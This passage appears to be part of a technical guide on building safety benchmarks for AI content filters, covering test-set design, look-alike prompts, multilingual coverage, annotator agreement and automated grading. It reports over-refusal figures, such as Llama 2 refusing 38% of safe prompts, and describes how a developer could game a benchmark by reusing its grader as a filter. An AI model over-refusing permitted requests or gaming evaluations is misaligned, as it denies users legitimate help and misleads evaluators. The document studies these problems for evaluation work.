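In its report on GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that its recent models handled the standard set of disallowed requests almost perfectly, so the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes. OpenAI replaced it with "Production Benchmarks", which it describes as conversations representative of challenging examples from its production traffic and still used for GPT-5.6. Anthropic has had to make a similar change, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced harder tests of the model's safeguards.

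Error rates on test sets chosen for difficulty don't measure how often users see a failure. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI warned that error rates on its production set do not represent average traffic. Those rates also measure the model's performance rather than a filter's.

Synthetic items can fill the gaps that live traffic leaves. For its voice model GPT-Live, OpenAI generated prompts to cover rare situations and converted them to speech. The model scored 1.00 on hate and 0.98 on self-harm, so this set too may soon be too easy to measure improvement. OpenAI found that failures on the production set could be subtler and less severe, and it regards the two kinds of set as complementary. By September 2026 it was also using people paid to provoke failures, and it reported GPT-6 Astra's results on challenging requests from both these testers and production.

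### Removing duplicates and unrealistic items

Raw collections from any of these sources contain duplicates and sentences that nobody would write. A program can find exact copies by ignoring capitals and spacing. To find paraphrases, it can convert each item to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and show a reviewer the pairs whose embeddings are closest. It should compare harmful items only with other harmful ones, because a harmful item and its benign look-alike may deliberately differ by a single word, and a program that compared everything would remove one of them.

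Templates and rewritten prompts need a stricter rule, because fifty versions of one sentence can fill a cell, but a filter that misses one version will probably miss most of the others. AILuminate's suppliers could write variants of an original prompt if they were not essentially the same prompt, and had to submit the template and an explanation. Keeping such a record for every item lets a team count the independent ideas in a cell.

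Realism is harder to check automatically. For AILuminate, 15 volunteers each read 30 to 50 prompts, a total of at most 750 readings across four languages. MLCommons also compared the lengths of its prompts and real users' messages. These checks would catch a supplier's generally poor work, but not a few hundred strange prompts in one category. Ng and colleagues had native speakers read every templated item they kept, and about 5% of the items the speakers reviewed were nonsensical.

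### Functional tests

A large, realistic sample shows how often a filter fails, but a team also needs to know what makes it fail. Functional tests, which come from software engineering, check one ability at a time with cases written for that purpose. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to hate speech in *HateCheck*. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people who worked on online hate at 16 non-governmental organisations, then listed 59 abilities and kept 29. Of these, 18 concern kinds of hateful text and 11 harmless text that resembles it. One of the tests reflects a complaint from several interviewees that moderation systems flagged people who quoted abuse to condemn it.

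The researchers wrote most of the cases as templates that name seven protected groups in turn. Five annotators labelled each case. On 22 of the 3,901 cases, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed every case made from the same templates as those 22, because removing only the 22 would have left some groups with fewer tests than others. This removed 173 cases and left 3,728.

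They tested two commercial classifiers on their own, with no language model behind them: Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, and SiftNinja, from a company called Two Hat. These are some of the results:

| Kind of text | Correct outcome | Perspective correct | SiftNinja correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open expression of hatred for a group | Flag | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Insult to a group by implication | Flag | 85.0% | 0.0% |
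| Neutral mention of a group | Pass | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Hateful idea that the sentence negates | Pass | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quotation of hate in order to condemn it | Pass | 15.6% | 79.8% |

Perspective caught nearly all open hatred, but it also flagged 96% of sentences like "no member of this group deserves to die." It seems to have reacted to individual words and ignored the meaning of the sentence. SiftNinja did well on harmless text mainly because it flagged very little text of any kind. These results are six years old and don't measure either company's current products, but they show why a test set needs both hateful and harmless items.

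*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that good results on HateCheck show only that a model has no weakness on the cases tested. Developers could also raise a model's score by training it on similar sentences, without improving it much elsewhere.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten other languages, with 27 tests for most of them. It omits the tests for reclaimed slurs, and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. In 2026, Ng and colleagues found that the old weaknesses persisted in general-purpose language models classifying text in four Southeast Asian languages. Without extra training, the models did well on threats and slurs, but poorly on negation and worst on quotations that condemn hate. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, had F1 scores between 80% and 89% in the four languages.

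Hate without slurs needs special attention because the usual ways of collecting test items miss it. A keyword search finds slurs and open threats, but not a sentence that compares a group to animals or presents contempt as a personal preference. In the table above, Perspective missed 15% of the implied insults but only 1.4% of the open hatred. The implied insults in HateCheck were also fairly obvious, since Röttger and colleagues included only cases with a clear label. They left out humour because their interviewees disagreed about when a joke is hateful. Filters probably do worse on the sarcasm and local idioms that such tests exclude.

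The example endpoint's team might require that at least 60 of the 200 harmful items in each hate subcategory contain no slur, profanity or threat, and ask people from the targeted groups to write some of these items. Annotators will disagree about them more often, so the team will need a plan for handling disagreements.

### Pairing safe and unsafe prompts

HateCheck's harmless cases differ from its hateful ones by as few words as possible. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses the same approach to test when language models refuse harmless requests. It contains 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten ways a safe prompt can resemble an unsafe one. Some use a violent word in a harmless sense, such as killing (stopping) a Python process. Others mention violence in a video game, ask for a definition of suicide or ask about a historical atrocity. The researchers then changed a few words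 to make 200 unsafe prompts, so that a model that complied with everything would also do badly.

XSTest tested models without separate filters. Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions given before each conversation), fully refused 38% of the 250 safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts about safe contexts, such as games and sport. GPT-4 fully refused only 16 of the 250 prompts, and 15 of those were about privacy, mostly the private details of fictional characters. A team concerned only with hate, self-harm and violence would have found almost no problems with GPT-4.

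Later work has extended these prompts and used them on filters. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, which models wrote and people then filtered and corrected. It also adds a multi-turn version. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* combined XSTest with a similar but harder set to get 1,569 safe queries for testing guard models.

Changing only a few words isolates what a filter reacts to, but it can produce sentences that no user would type. One group of XSTest prompts, for example, is about discrimination against white grapes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard model for prompts, bases its benign examples on legitimate purposes such as education, journalism and medicine, so that each is a prompt a user might plausibly send. However, a journalist's question may differ from a harmful one in length, tone and vocabulary as well as purpose, and a filter could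 use any of these differences to tell them apart.

*Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) addresses part of this problem by testing medical filters on 4,875 pairs of prompts, with each pair on the same clinical topic. In its largest dataset, one language model rewrote harmful medical requests and produced a legitimate counterpart for each in a single process. The unsafe prompts average 123.5 characters and the safe ones 123.8, so length does not help a filter tell them apart.

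The example endpoint's team could use both methods in its core set, making some look-alikes by changing a word or two and basing others on real purposes, matched for language, subject and length. The false positive rate on these items will be higher than in ordinary traffic, because most users never mention anything that looks harmful.

A benchmark should report results on harmful and benign items separately, because one can improve while the other gets worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an example from tests of Mythos 5.1's own responses. The model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

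### Languages and dialects

Translating the English items is the cheapest way to cover the other seven languages in the grid. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them on safety, and found that most relied at least partly on translation. Only eight consisted entirely of items written by native speakers.

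Translation can damage test items. When ChatGPT was tried as a translator for one Chinese and English benchmark, it refused some unsafe text and toned down some of the rest. LinguaSafe reports errors in 71% of its Bengali translations, which fell to 12% after a language model reworked the text and people corrected it. Even a perfect translation covers only the harms in the English original. Researchers in Indonesia identified seven local categories of harm, including regional separatism, that MLCommons and Llama Guard do not list.

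Native writers avoid many of these problems, but they cost more and can leave other gaps in coverage. Specialist translators, who adapt a text to the local culture, cost between $19 and $54 an hour for one benchmark in 28 languages. For an Arabic benchmark, 110 native speakers from eight countries wrote 12,000 prompts, but about two thirds of the writers came from Egypt.

Dialects and mixed languages get even less attention. Mustafa and Wu judged that 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks made no allowance for them. That count is approximate, because when the second author rescored 12 of the 37 benchmarks, the two agreed exactly on only about half of the scores, and agreement about dialects was among the lowest. They then tightened the definitions and rescored.

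*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) shows why dialects matter. Each of its 8,270 harmful prompts appears in standard Arabic and in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic, for a total of 49,620 items. The repetition is useful here because each request stays the same while the dialect changes. The researchers used guard models to grade the responses of Arabic language models. The safest models in standard Arabic mostly remained the safest in the dialects, but a model's results in standard Arabic didn't predict whether it would do better or worse in a dialect, or by how much.

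Filters tested on their own can vary much more across languages. Mustafa and Wu cite results from RabakBench, a benchmark for Singapore, on which the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 79% in Singlish, the local form of English, and 2% in Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 67% in Singlish and less than 0.1% in Chinese. An average over all the languages would hide that these filters gave some users almost no protection.

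Harmless text in these languages also needs testing, but only five of the 27 safety benchmarks measured false positives systematically. One of them tested filters that treat text as a likely attack if a language model assigns it a low probability. These filters blocked 87% of harmless queries in Bengali and 98% of harmless queries that mixed languages. Filters that classify text by harm category work differently and may do much better, but a team can't assume so without testing them on benign look-alikes written in each language it serves.

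## Human labels and disagreement between annotators

The writer of a test item usually has a label in mind, but other people may read the item differently. Suppose the example endpoint's core set includes a prompt asking for a comic song in which tenants hang their landlord. The writer meant it as a benign look-alike for violence, but a colleague thinks it glorifies murder. The team needs a procedure for choosing the label, because the label determines whether the benchmark counts a block as correct or as an error.

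### From guidelines to a final label

The procedure starts with written guidelines for the annotators, the people who assign the labels, on what the category definitions leave open. In its 2024 pilot, MLCommons asked annotators to judge 2,000 chatbot responses. It told them to assume a general-purpose assistant and a user in North America or Western Europe, and to flag garbled responses. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* includes these guidelines. For the landlord song, the guidelines would need a rule about violence in comic fiction.

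A short definition is a poor substitute for detailed guidelines. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave personal opinions, and any two of its members agreed on 74% of posts on average. Agreement was 73% in the second group, which had a short definition of hate speech, and 94% in the third, which had detailed guidelines. A team that gives annotators only a vendor's one-line category definitions may therefore get little more than the annotators' personal opinions.

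*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes the annotator training for ModerationBench, a September 2026 benchmark of about 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers separately labelled 100 posts using Bluesky's official definitions. They then went through every disagreement together and wrote a codebook with rules for difficult cases, such as figurative violent language.

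At least two trained annotators label each item without seeing each other's answers. Annotators who judge responses also shouldn't know which system wrote them. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) hid the chatbots' names from the clinicians who rated the conversations. They also measured agreement between the clinicians after every 30 conversations, in case the clinicians' standards had drifted.

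When two annotators disagree, they can discuss the item or pass it to a third person. Majumdar and colleagues did both. On the first 1,000 posts, discussion resolved 21 of 31 disagreements and improved the codebook, and a third annotator decided the other 10. For later batches, the third annotator decided every dispute. Some items have no usable label. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024) dropped 14 posts about games and comics because none of its annotators could understand them.

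The last step is an audit, in which someone else checks a random sample of the finished labels, including those on which both annotators agreed. In *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025), experts checked 100 random items in each category. The category for self-harm without suicidal intent had only 115 items, so the audit covered nearly all of them.

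A benchmark is more useful if it keeps each annotator's label as well as the final one. The dataset card for *ModerationBench* lists a single human decision for each post, so when a filter's label differs from that decision, users can't tell whether the annotators also disagreed with each other.

### Cohen's kappa

The percentage of items on which two annotators agree can look high for a trivial reason. If nearly all the items are acceptable, two people who label everything "acceptable" without reading it will agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

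κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose that annotators A and B label 100 test items:

| | B: harmful | B: acceptable | Total |
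|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| A: acceptable | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 45 = 85 items, so pₒ is 0.85. By chance, both would choose "harmful" on 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5% of items and "acceptable" on 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5%, so pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement among more than two annotators. In the Twitter experiment, Fleiss' kappa was 0.20 when annotators gave their personal opinions, 0.15 with the short definition and 0.78 with detailed guidelines.

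For ModerationBench, Majumdar and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.813, which they call substantial. The benchmark has four parts, and the annotators' disagreements were spread very unevenly among them:

| Posts (about 1,000 of each) | Finally labelled unsafe | Disagreements | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 31 | 0.4 |
| Flagged by Bluesky | 83.7% | 163 | 0.4 |
| Similar to flagged posts, but not flagged | 34.6% | 120 | 0.7 |
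| From verified organisations | 0% | 0 | Undefined |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two, assuming that each annotator marked posts unsafe about as often as the final labels do. The same calculation for all four parts together gives 0.81, which matches the published figure.

The combined kappa is higher than that of any single part because the combined set includes many easy contrasts, such as a news agency's posts against posts that Bluesky had already flagged. Among the random posts, the annotators disagreed about 31 and labelled only 27 unsafe in the end. A kappa of 0.813 can therefore occur even when there is a lot of doubt about which posts in ordinary traffic are harmful, and kappas from benchmarks with different mixtures of items are hard to compare.

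ModerationBench contains social-media posts, many with images, but no prompts to a language model. Its annotators judged each post without the surrounding thread, and none of the labels come from professional moderators. Most of the disagreements involved rudeness, intolerance or threats, the categories closest to hate and violence, so a team labelling prompts in those categories might well see lower agreement than the overall figure.

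### Three causes of disagreement

A low kappa shows that annotators disagree, but the team must know why before it can act. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish disagreements caused by mistakes, unclear policy and real differences of judgement. They looked for all three in DICES, a dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built to study how raters' backgrounds affect safety labels (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). In the part that Oesterling and colleagues used, 123 Americans of varied age, gender and ethnicity each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations.

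Oesterling and colleagues fitted simple rules, such as "unsafe if the model changes the subject after a false claim", to each rater's labels. They then compared these rules with ones fitted to safety experts' labels.

Some raters misunderstood the task. They were supposed to judge the chatbot's last reply, but they marked conversations unsafe when the user had said something harmful and the chatbot had responded safely. Clearer instructions, more training and quality checks on each rater's work would remedy this.

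Other disagreements came from gaps in the policy. When a user said something offensive, the chatbot sometimes changed the subject or asked a friendly follow-up question. The experts labelled such replies safe, while some raters thought the chatbot should have objected. The policy had no rule that settled this, so more careful rating would not have helped. Fixing the problem requires writing the missing rule and relabelling the items it affects.

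The third kind of disagreement can persist when everyone understands the rules. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide such cases, ideally after hearing both sides.

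The last two causes are hard to separate, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because writing a missing rule often means choosing between people's values. Some apparent differences may also come from careless work. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 raters for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, but the later analysis appears to include them.

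A small team can get some of the same information by asking annotators to name the rule behind each label. If one annotator for the landlord song overlooked the rule on comic fiction, the disagreement comes from a mistake. If both cite the rule but read it differently, the rule needs rewriting. If they agree on what it means but one thinks it is wrong, the decision is up to the policy's owner. People's explanations of their decisions are not always reliable, but they can still expose bad rules. For *Harmful Suicide Content Detection*, annotators gave reasons for their labels and commented on doubtful cases, and the researchers revised the instructions after each phase.

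### Does a majority vote give the correct label?

Many datasets resolve disagreements by majority vote. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Each item has one correct label.
2. Each annotator is more likely than not to choose it.
3. Annotators make their mistakes independently of one another.

A majority is therefore more likely to be right than a single annotator, and adding annotators makes it even more reliable. For example, if three annotators are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time.

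Research on annotators' backgrounds casts doubt on all three premises. Röttger and colleagues cite studies in which LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely than others to rate random comments as toxic, and non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If the correct label depends on who is reading, the first premise is false. The second can fail for coded insults that few outsiders recognise. If each of three annotators has only a 40% chance of spotting such an insult, a majority vote will catch it only 35% of the time. The third is doubtful because people with similar backgrounds may overlook the same things.

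The result of a vote also depends on who was recruited. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority had labelled safe. Their method detected less of this dissent among women, white raters and Gen Z raters, who were the largest gender, racial and age groups and so had more influence on the majority.

The usual reply is that a filter enforces a policy rather than measuring opinion. Röttger and colleagues call labelling "descriptive" if it records what people believe and "prescriptive" if it applies one stated view. A company's filter needs prescriptive labels, and the correct label is whatever the policy implies, even if annotators dislike it. The annotators given detailed guidelines agreed closely, which suggests that people can mostly set their own opinions aside.

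This reply restores the first premise, but it doesn't show that the majority is right. In DICES, the majority of raters disagreed with the safety experts on 34% of conversations. In 30% the experts' label was unsafe and the majority's was safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. The experts write the guidelines for this kind of work, so if the policy decides, the majority was wrong about a third of the time. (DICES also covers misinformation and political bias, and the figure for hate or violence alone could be different.)

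Guidelines also have gaps, and annotators fill them with their own views. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend diverse annotators even for prescriptive labelling, and warn that a policy written without marginalised people may disregard their beliefs. Ghosh and colleagues' AILuminate guidelines, for example, follow American cultural norms.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority. In their method, however, a rule can only mark text as unsafe, so a filter that followed the combined rules would block more acceptable text. For the example endpoint, it seems better to treat a minority's objection as a reason to review the policy. In routine disputes among trained annotators, the majority label can stand, but if the dissenter cites a specific rule or belongs to the group the text is about, the item should go to the policy's owner.

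### How label errors limit a score

Suppose that 5% of the items labelled harmful are in fact acceptable. A perfect filter blocks all the truly harmful items and lets these through, so its measured recall is 95%. In general,

measured recall = (1 − e) × R + e × F

where e is the share of items labelled harmful that are really acceptable, R is the filter's true recall, and F is the share of the mislabelled items that it blocks.

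The example endpoint's filter blocked 190 of 200 items labelled harmful, so its measured recall was 95%. If 10 of the 200 labels are wrong and the filter let through exactly those 10 items, its true recall is 190 / 190, or 100%. If it instead blocked all 10 mislabelled items, it missed 10 harmful ones, and its true recall is 180 / 190, or 94.7%.

Rereading the 10 items that got through would take only a few minutes and would show which is closer to the truth. But a team that rereads only the filter's apparent misses will correct errors only in the filter's favour, so it should also reread a random sample of the items the filter blocked.

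With these labels, a worse filter can score higher. To reach a measured recall of 98%, a filter has to block 196 of the 200 items, including at least 6 that are acceptable. A filter trained on labels from the same annotators may learn to repeat their errors, and could then score higher than a perfect filter.

Harmful items wrongly labelled acceptable raise the measured false positive rate. If 4 of the 200 items labelled acceptable are really harmful, a perfect filter will block them and have a measured false positive rate of 2%. The example endpoint's measured rate was 3%, so four such errors could account for most of it.

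Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, had two clinicians review 794 messages on suicide and self-harm from Aegis 2.0, NVIDIA's public dataset for training and testing filters. The clinicians changed 55 labels (6.9%), 29 from unsafe to safe and 26 from safe to unsafe. About 400 messages had each label, so a filter that matched the clinicians exactly would have a recall of only about 93% and a false positive rate of between 6% and 7% when scored against the original labels.

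Some of the changes may not have been corrections. The clinicians judged whether a message showed a mental health crisis, which may differ from NVIDIA's definition of unsafe. They also co-authored a paper that introduced a rival filter and tested it on the new labels.

### Expert labels for self-harm

The case for expert labels is strongest for self-harm because people often express distress indirectly. MLCommons used psychiatric experts from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, but Ghosh and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and left its findings to a separate report. They don't report how many unacceptable responses ordinary annotators miss, so the study offers a good reason to use experts and a method for doing so, but little evidence of how much they improve the labels.

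Experts also disagree. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. The review tested the model's responses and didn't involve a content filter.

The clinicians' agreement percentages are not corrected for chance. If clinicians rated half the responses desirable, the percentages would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54. If they rated 80% desirable, kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. But OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations, and clinicians would probably agree more often about typical ones.

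Bentley and colleagues got better agreement with a more structured method. Three of six clinicians reviewed each of 90 simulated conversations and rated the chatbot on five aspects of safety, such as whether it noticed the risk and whether it directed the user to human help. The clinicians used a form with 30 specific items and had trained with it beforehand. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians gave the same rating in 75% of cases. This equals about 83% agreement for an average pair, compared with OpenAI's 71% to 77%.

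The form may explain much of the agreement, but the conversations were also different. Some of the agreement was automatic, because a clinician who saw no sign of risk had to mark the remaining aspects "not relevant".

Labelling a text for a filter is a narrower task than judging whether a chatbot handled a conversation well. In *Harmful Suicide Content Detection*, a doctor and a psychiatry professor sorted online posts into categories of suicide content and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 after the second phase. Nelson and colleagues report 0.99 for two clinicians on 1,800 simulated messages, but those messages were easy to label. Half dealt with matters like appointments and insurance, and about 91% of the crisis messages in the other half stated the risk explicitly.

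The example endpoint's core set has 2,400 self-harm items, counting both harmful items and look-alikes. The raters in DICES took a median of two minutes per conversation. At that speed, two clinicians would need a total of 160 hours to each read every item. It would be cheaper to have two trained annotators label every item and clinicians decide the disputed ones. The clinicians would also have to check a random sample of the undisputed items, because both annotators could miss the same veiled reference to suicide.

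### Labels from language models

Language models can label far more text than clinicians can, so some teams use both. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), which covers mental health crises in social-media posts, has 600 test items labelled by clinicians and about 4,000 training items labelled by a majority vote of several models. This division is sensible because wrong labels in a test set affect every score, while a few in the training data may do little harm.

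Models often disagree on the most serious texts. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a dataset on suicide risk in Chinese group chats, gave 11,189 items to several models and combined their answers in a weighted vote. The vote reached consensus on 7,148 items, or 64%. Of the 410 items whose most common label was suicide attempt, fewer than 4% were labelled unanimously. A benchmark that kept only unanimous items would lose almost all of these.

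Texts on which models disagree are good candidates for human annotation. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares model and human labels from 14 studies. On texts that divided the human annotators, models agreed much less with the humans and disagreed more with each other. This suggests that many of these disagreements come from ambiguous texts or instructions and would remain with a better model.

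Oesterling and colleagues found that pairs of older models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of chatbot answers about drugs and weapons. At those rates, two models labelling the example endpoint's 7,200 items would leave 720 to 1,440 for people to decide.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a label is right, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes. In the GMP benchmark, human experts decided only the cases on which all three models disagreed, so an error shared by two of them could remain in the labels. If the filter under test is built on one of the models that labelled the data, it will get credit for repeating that model's errors. People therefore need to check a random sample of the labels on which the models agreed, as well as the disputed ones.

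Results on ModerationBench suggest that such checks are most necessary where harm is rare. With Bluesky's full policy in its prompt, Gemini 3.5 found 97% of the unsafe posts among those Bluesky had already flagged, and 88% of the posts it marked unsafe were unsafe according to the annotators. On random posts, the figures fell to 67% and 55%. The figures for random posts are very uncertain because only 27 of these posts were unsafe and the annotators had disagreed on 31.

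### The strain of reading harmful text

People still have to read a lot of this material. The example endpoint's core set has 3,600 harmful items, and each needs at least two readers.

For *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025), annotators read accounts of suicide deaths. A supervising expert held regular debriefings, offered individual appointments, and told them to stop and do something enjoyable if they felt even slightly inclined to. The *SuiChat-CN* team assessed whether annotators were psychologically suited to the work before they began, talked with them regularly during it, and arranged a final consultation. In the guidelines for its 2024 pilot, MLCommons told annotators to monitor their own wellbeing and to do nothing that made them uncomfortable. Annotators who are paid by the item may be reluctant to follow this advice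 unless someone else is also watching for signs of distress.

Annotators who are free to stop will probably skip the worst items most often. If the team drops every item without two labels, the benchmark will lose much of its high-severity material, so skipped items should go to another annotator.

Hateful text may be hardest on annotators from the groups it attacks, but their judgement is especially valuable for coded insults. A benchmark team can limit their exposure by giving them only the disputed items about their own group and a small sample of the rest.

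## Automated grading of responses

A test of the whole endpoint needs a grader to decide whether each response breaks the policy, because the served model writes new responses to the same fixed prompts on every run. A test of the filter alone needs no grader, because its text stays the same and already has labels.

Suppose the example endpoint's filter blocks 95% of the 3,600 harmful prompts in the core set and 3% of the 3,600 look-alikes. The model then responds to 180 harmful prompts and 3,492 look-alikes. At two minutes per response, one person would need about 122 hours to read the output of a single run.

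Phrase lists can find many refusals but are poor at finding harmful answers. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), which examines how the form of a request changes models' responses, tried a phrase detector alongside a language-model grader. The detector labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

### From policy to verdict

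A grader is usually a language model that receives the policy, the prompt and the response. It needs the prompt because a reply such as "yes, go ahead" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. The policy has to be specific. *Between Help and Harm*, which graded chatbots' replies to people in crisis, defines harmful, insufficient and exemplary support separately for each of six kinds of crisis.

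The grader returns a verdict, often with a score and a short reason, and the harness has to parse it, which fails surprisingly often. *aipsy-judge* (2026) gave seven open-weight models the same instructions for grading the psychological safety of chatbots, and six were unusable. Llama 3.1 8B returned a parseable verdict for only 22% of items. Qwen3 14B followed the format but gave nearly everything a high mark and caught only 2% of the safety failures. If the harness counted a missing verdict as "safe", both models would look like lenient graders, although they need different fixes.

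### AILuminate's grader

AILuminate grades responses with several models, partly because a single model might rate systems from its own developer too highly. Ghosh and colleagues describe using both open guard models with extra training for this benchmark and general-purpose language models with specially written instructions.

For the training data, MLCommons collected several AI systems' responses to its practice prompts and hired two companies to label them. Three raters judged each response as violating or non-violating, and the majority judgment became its label.

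Each member of the jury assigns a probability to "safe" and to "unsafe". MLCommons measures how uncertain the member is with entropy:

H = −[p(safe) × log p(safe) + p(unsafe) × log p(unsafe)]

Entropy is 1 bit when the two labels are equally likely, 0.47 bits when the split is 90% to 10%, and 0.08 bits when it is 99% to 1%. Low entropy means a confident classification, and earlier research found that confident classifications are more often correct. MLCommons adjusts each ensemble member's labels with an entropy threshold, which it can tune to make the member stricter or more lenient.

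The exact rule is confidential, but a simple version would accept "safe" only when entropy is below 0.47 and count everything else as unsafe. With only two labels, this is the same as requiring a probability of at least 90% for "safe". If a member assigns "safe" a probability of 80%, the entropy is 0.72, so the response would count as a violation.

A grader's false-unsafe rate is the share of safe responses it calls unsafe, and its false-safe rate is the share of unsafe responses it calls safe. MLCommons chose its method for combining the jury's verdicts mainly to keep the false-safe rate low and to get repeatable results. Most of the systems it tests have had safety training and seldom produce violations, so a grader that missed those few would be of little use. As a result, the grader has a high false-unsafe rate and probably reports more violations than there are.

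MLCommons keeps its grader's models, training data and method of combining verdicts secret. A developer who had the grader could use it as a filter in their own system, blocking every response it would mark as a violation. The system would get a perfect score but could still produce every harmful response that the grader misses. The secrecy is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the official grading or looking for its weak points.

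Ghosh and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in AILuminate's scores: the choice of prompts, variation in a system's responses, and grader error. Grader error is the largest source they have observed. They use the grader's two error rates to calculate upper and lower bounds for each system's score, and the range between them can span more than one grade. MLCommons grades most systems relative to a reference system judged by the same grader, which cancels much of the bias. This works only if the grader makes similar errors on both systems, and the benchmark's list of possible failures includes the grader making different errors on each.

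### Correcting for the grader's errors

If a team knows both error rates, it can estimate the true violation rate. The grader flags most of the truly unsafe responses and, by mistake, some of the safe ones:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-safe rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-unsafe rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-unsafe rate) / (1 − false-unsafe rate − false-safe rate)

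If the grader flags 4% of the endpoint's responses, with a false-unsafe rate of 3% and a false-safe rate of 10%, the true unsafe rate is (0.04 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03 − 0.10) = 0.01 / 0.87, or about 1.1%. In 10,000 responses, about 115 would be unsafe, and the grader would flag 103 of them. It would also flag 297 safe responses, so about three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

Epidemiologists use the Rogan–Gladen estimator to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders, estimating their error rates from a sample that people have labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's statistical behaviour, assuming that this sample is independent of the test responses.

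### When the correction fails

When violations are rare, the corrected violation rate depends heavily on the estimated false-unsafe rate. If the grader wrongly flagged 9 of 300 responses that people had labelled safe, the estimated false-unsafe rate would be 3%. Another sample of 300 could easily contain 6 or 12 such errors, which would make the corrected violation rate 2.3% or zero, respectively. A false-unsafe estimate of 5% would make the corrected rate negative, which is impossible.

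A weak grader makes this worse because the formula divides by a small number. If the two error rates add up to 90%, the denominator is 0.1, which multiplies any error in the numerator by ten.

Comparisons between versions are even less reliable. Suppose a new version of the example endpoint reduces the true violation rate from 1.1% to 0.5%, but explains its refusals at greater length and names the harm. The grader mistakes more of these refusals for violations, so its false-unsafe rate rises from 3% to 5%, and it now flags 5.4% of responses. A team that still used the old error rates would calculate a true rate of 2.8% and wrongly conclude that the violation rate had more than doubled.

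Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with graders marking answers to biology exam questions. With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, the denominator was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. Applying the grader's error rates on one model's answers to both models could produce a confident result in favour of the wrong model. In simulations with a weak grader and a large difference in error rates between the models, the corrected comparison was worse than the one from raw verdicts.

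Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's error rates separately for each model before assuming they are the same across models. This makes the formula much less appealing, since the team hoped to label one sample and reuse it. But if the rates turn out to be stable for a particular grader and group of models, later tests can share them.

### When the grader and the filter overlap

AILuminate keeps its grader secret to stop developers from using it as a filter, but a team can create the same problem by accident if it builds its grader and filter from the same model. Suppose the served model writes 100 harmful responses and the filter blocks 80. A separate grader with a false-safe rate of 10% would flag about 18 of the remaining 20. A grader with the same model, instructions and threshold as the filter would flag none, because the filter has already classified all 20 as safe, so the endpoint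 would get a perfect score whether its filter was good or bad.

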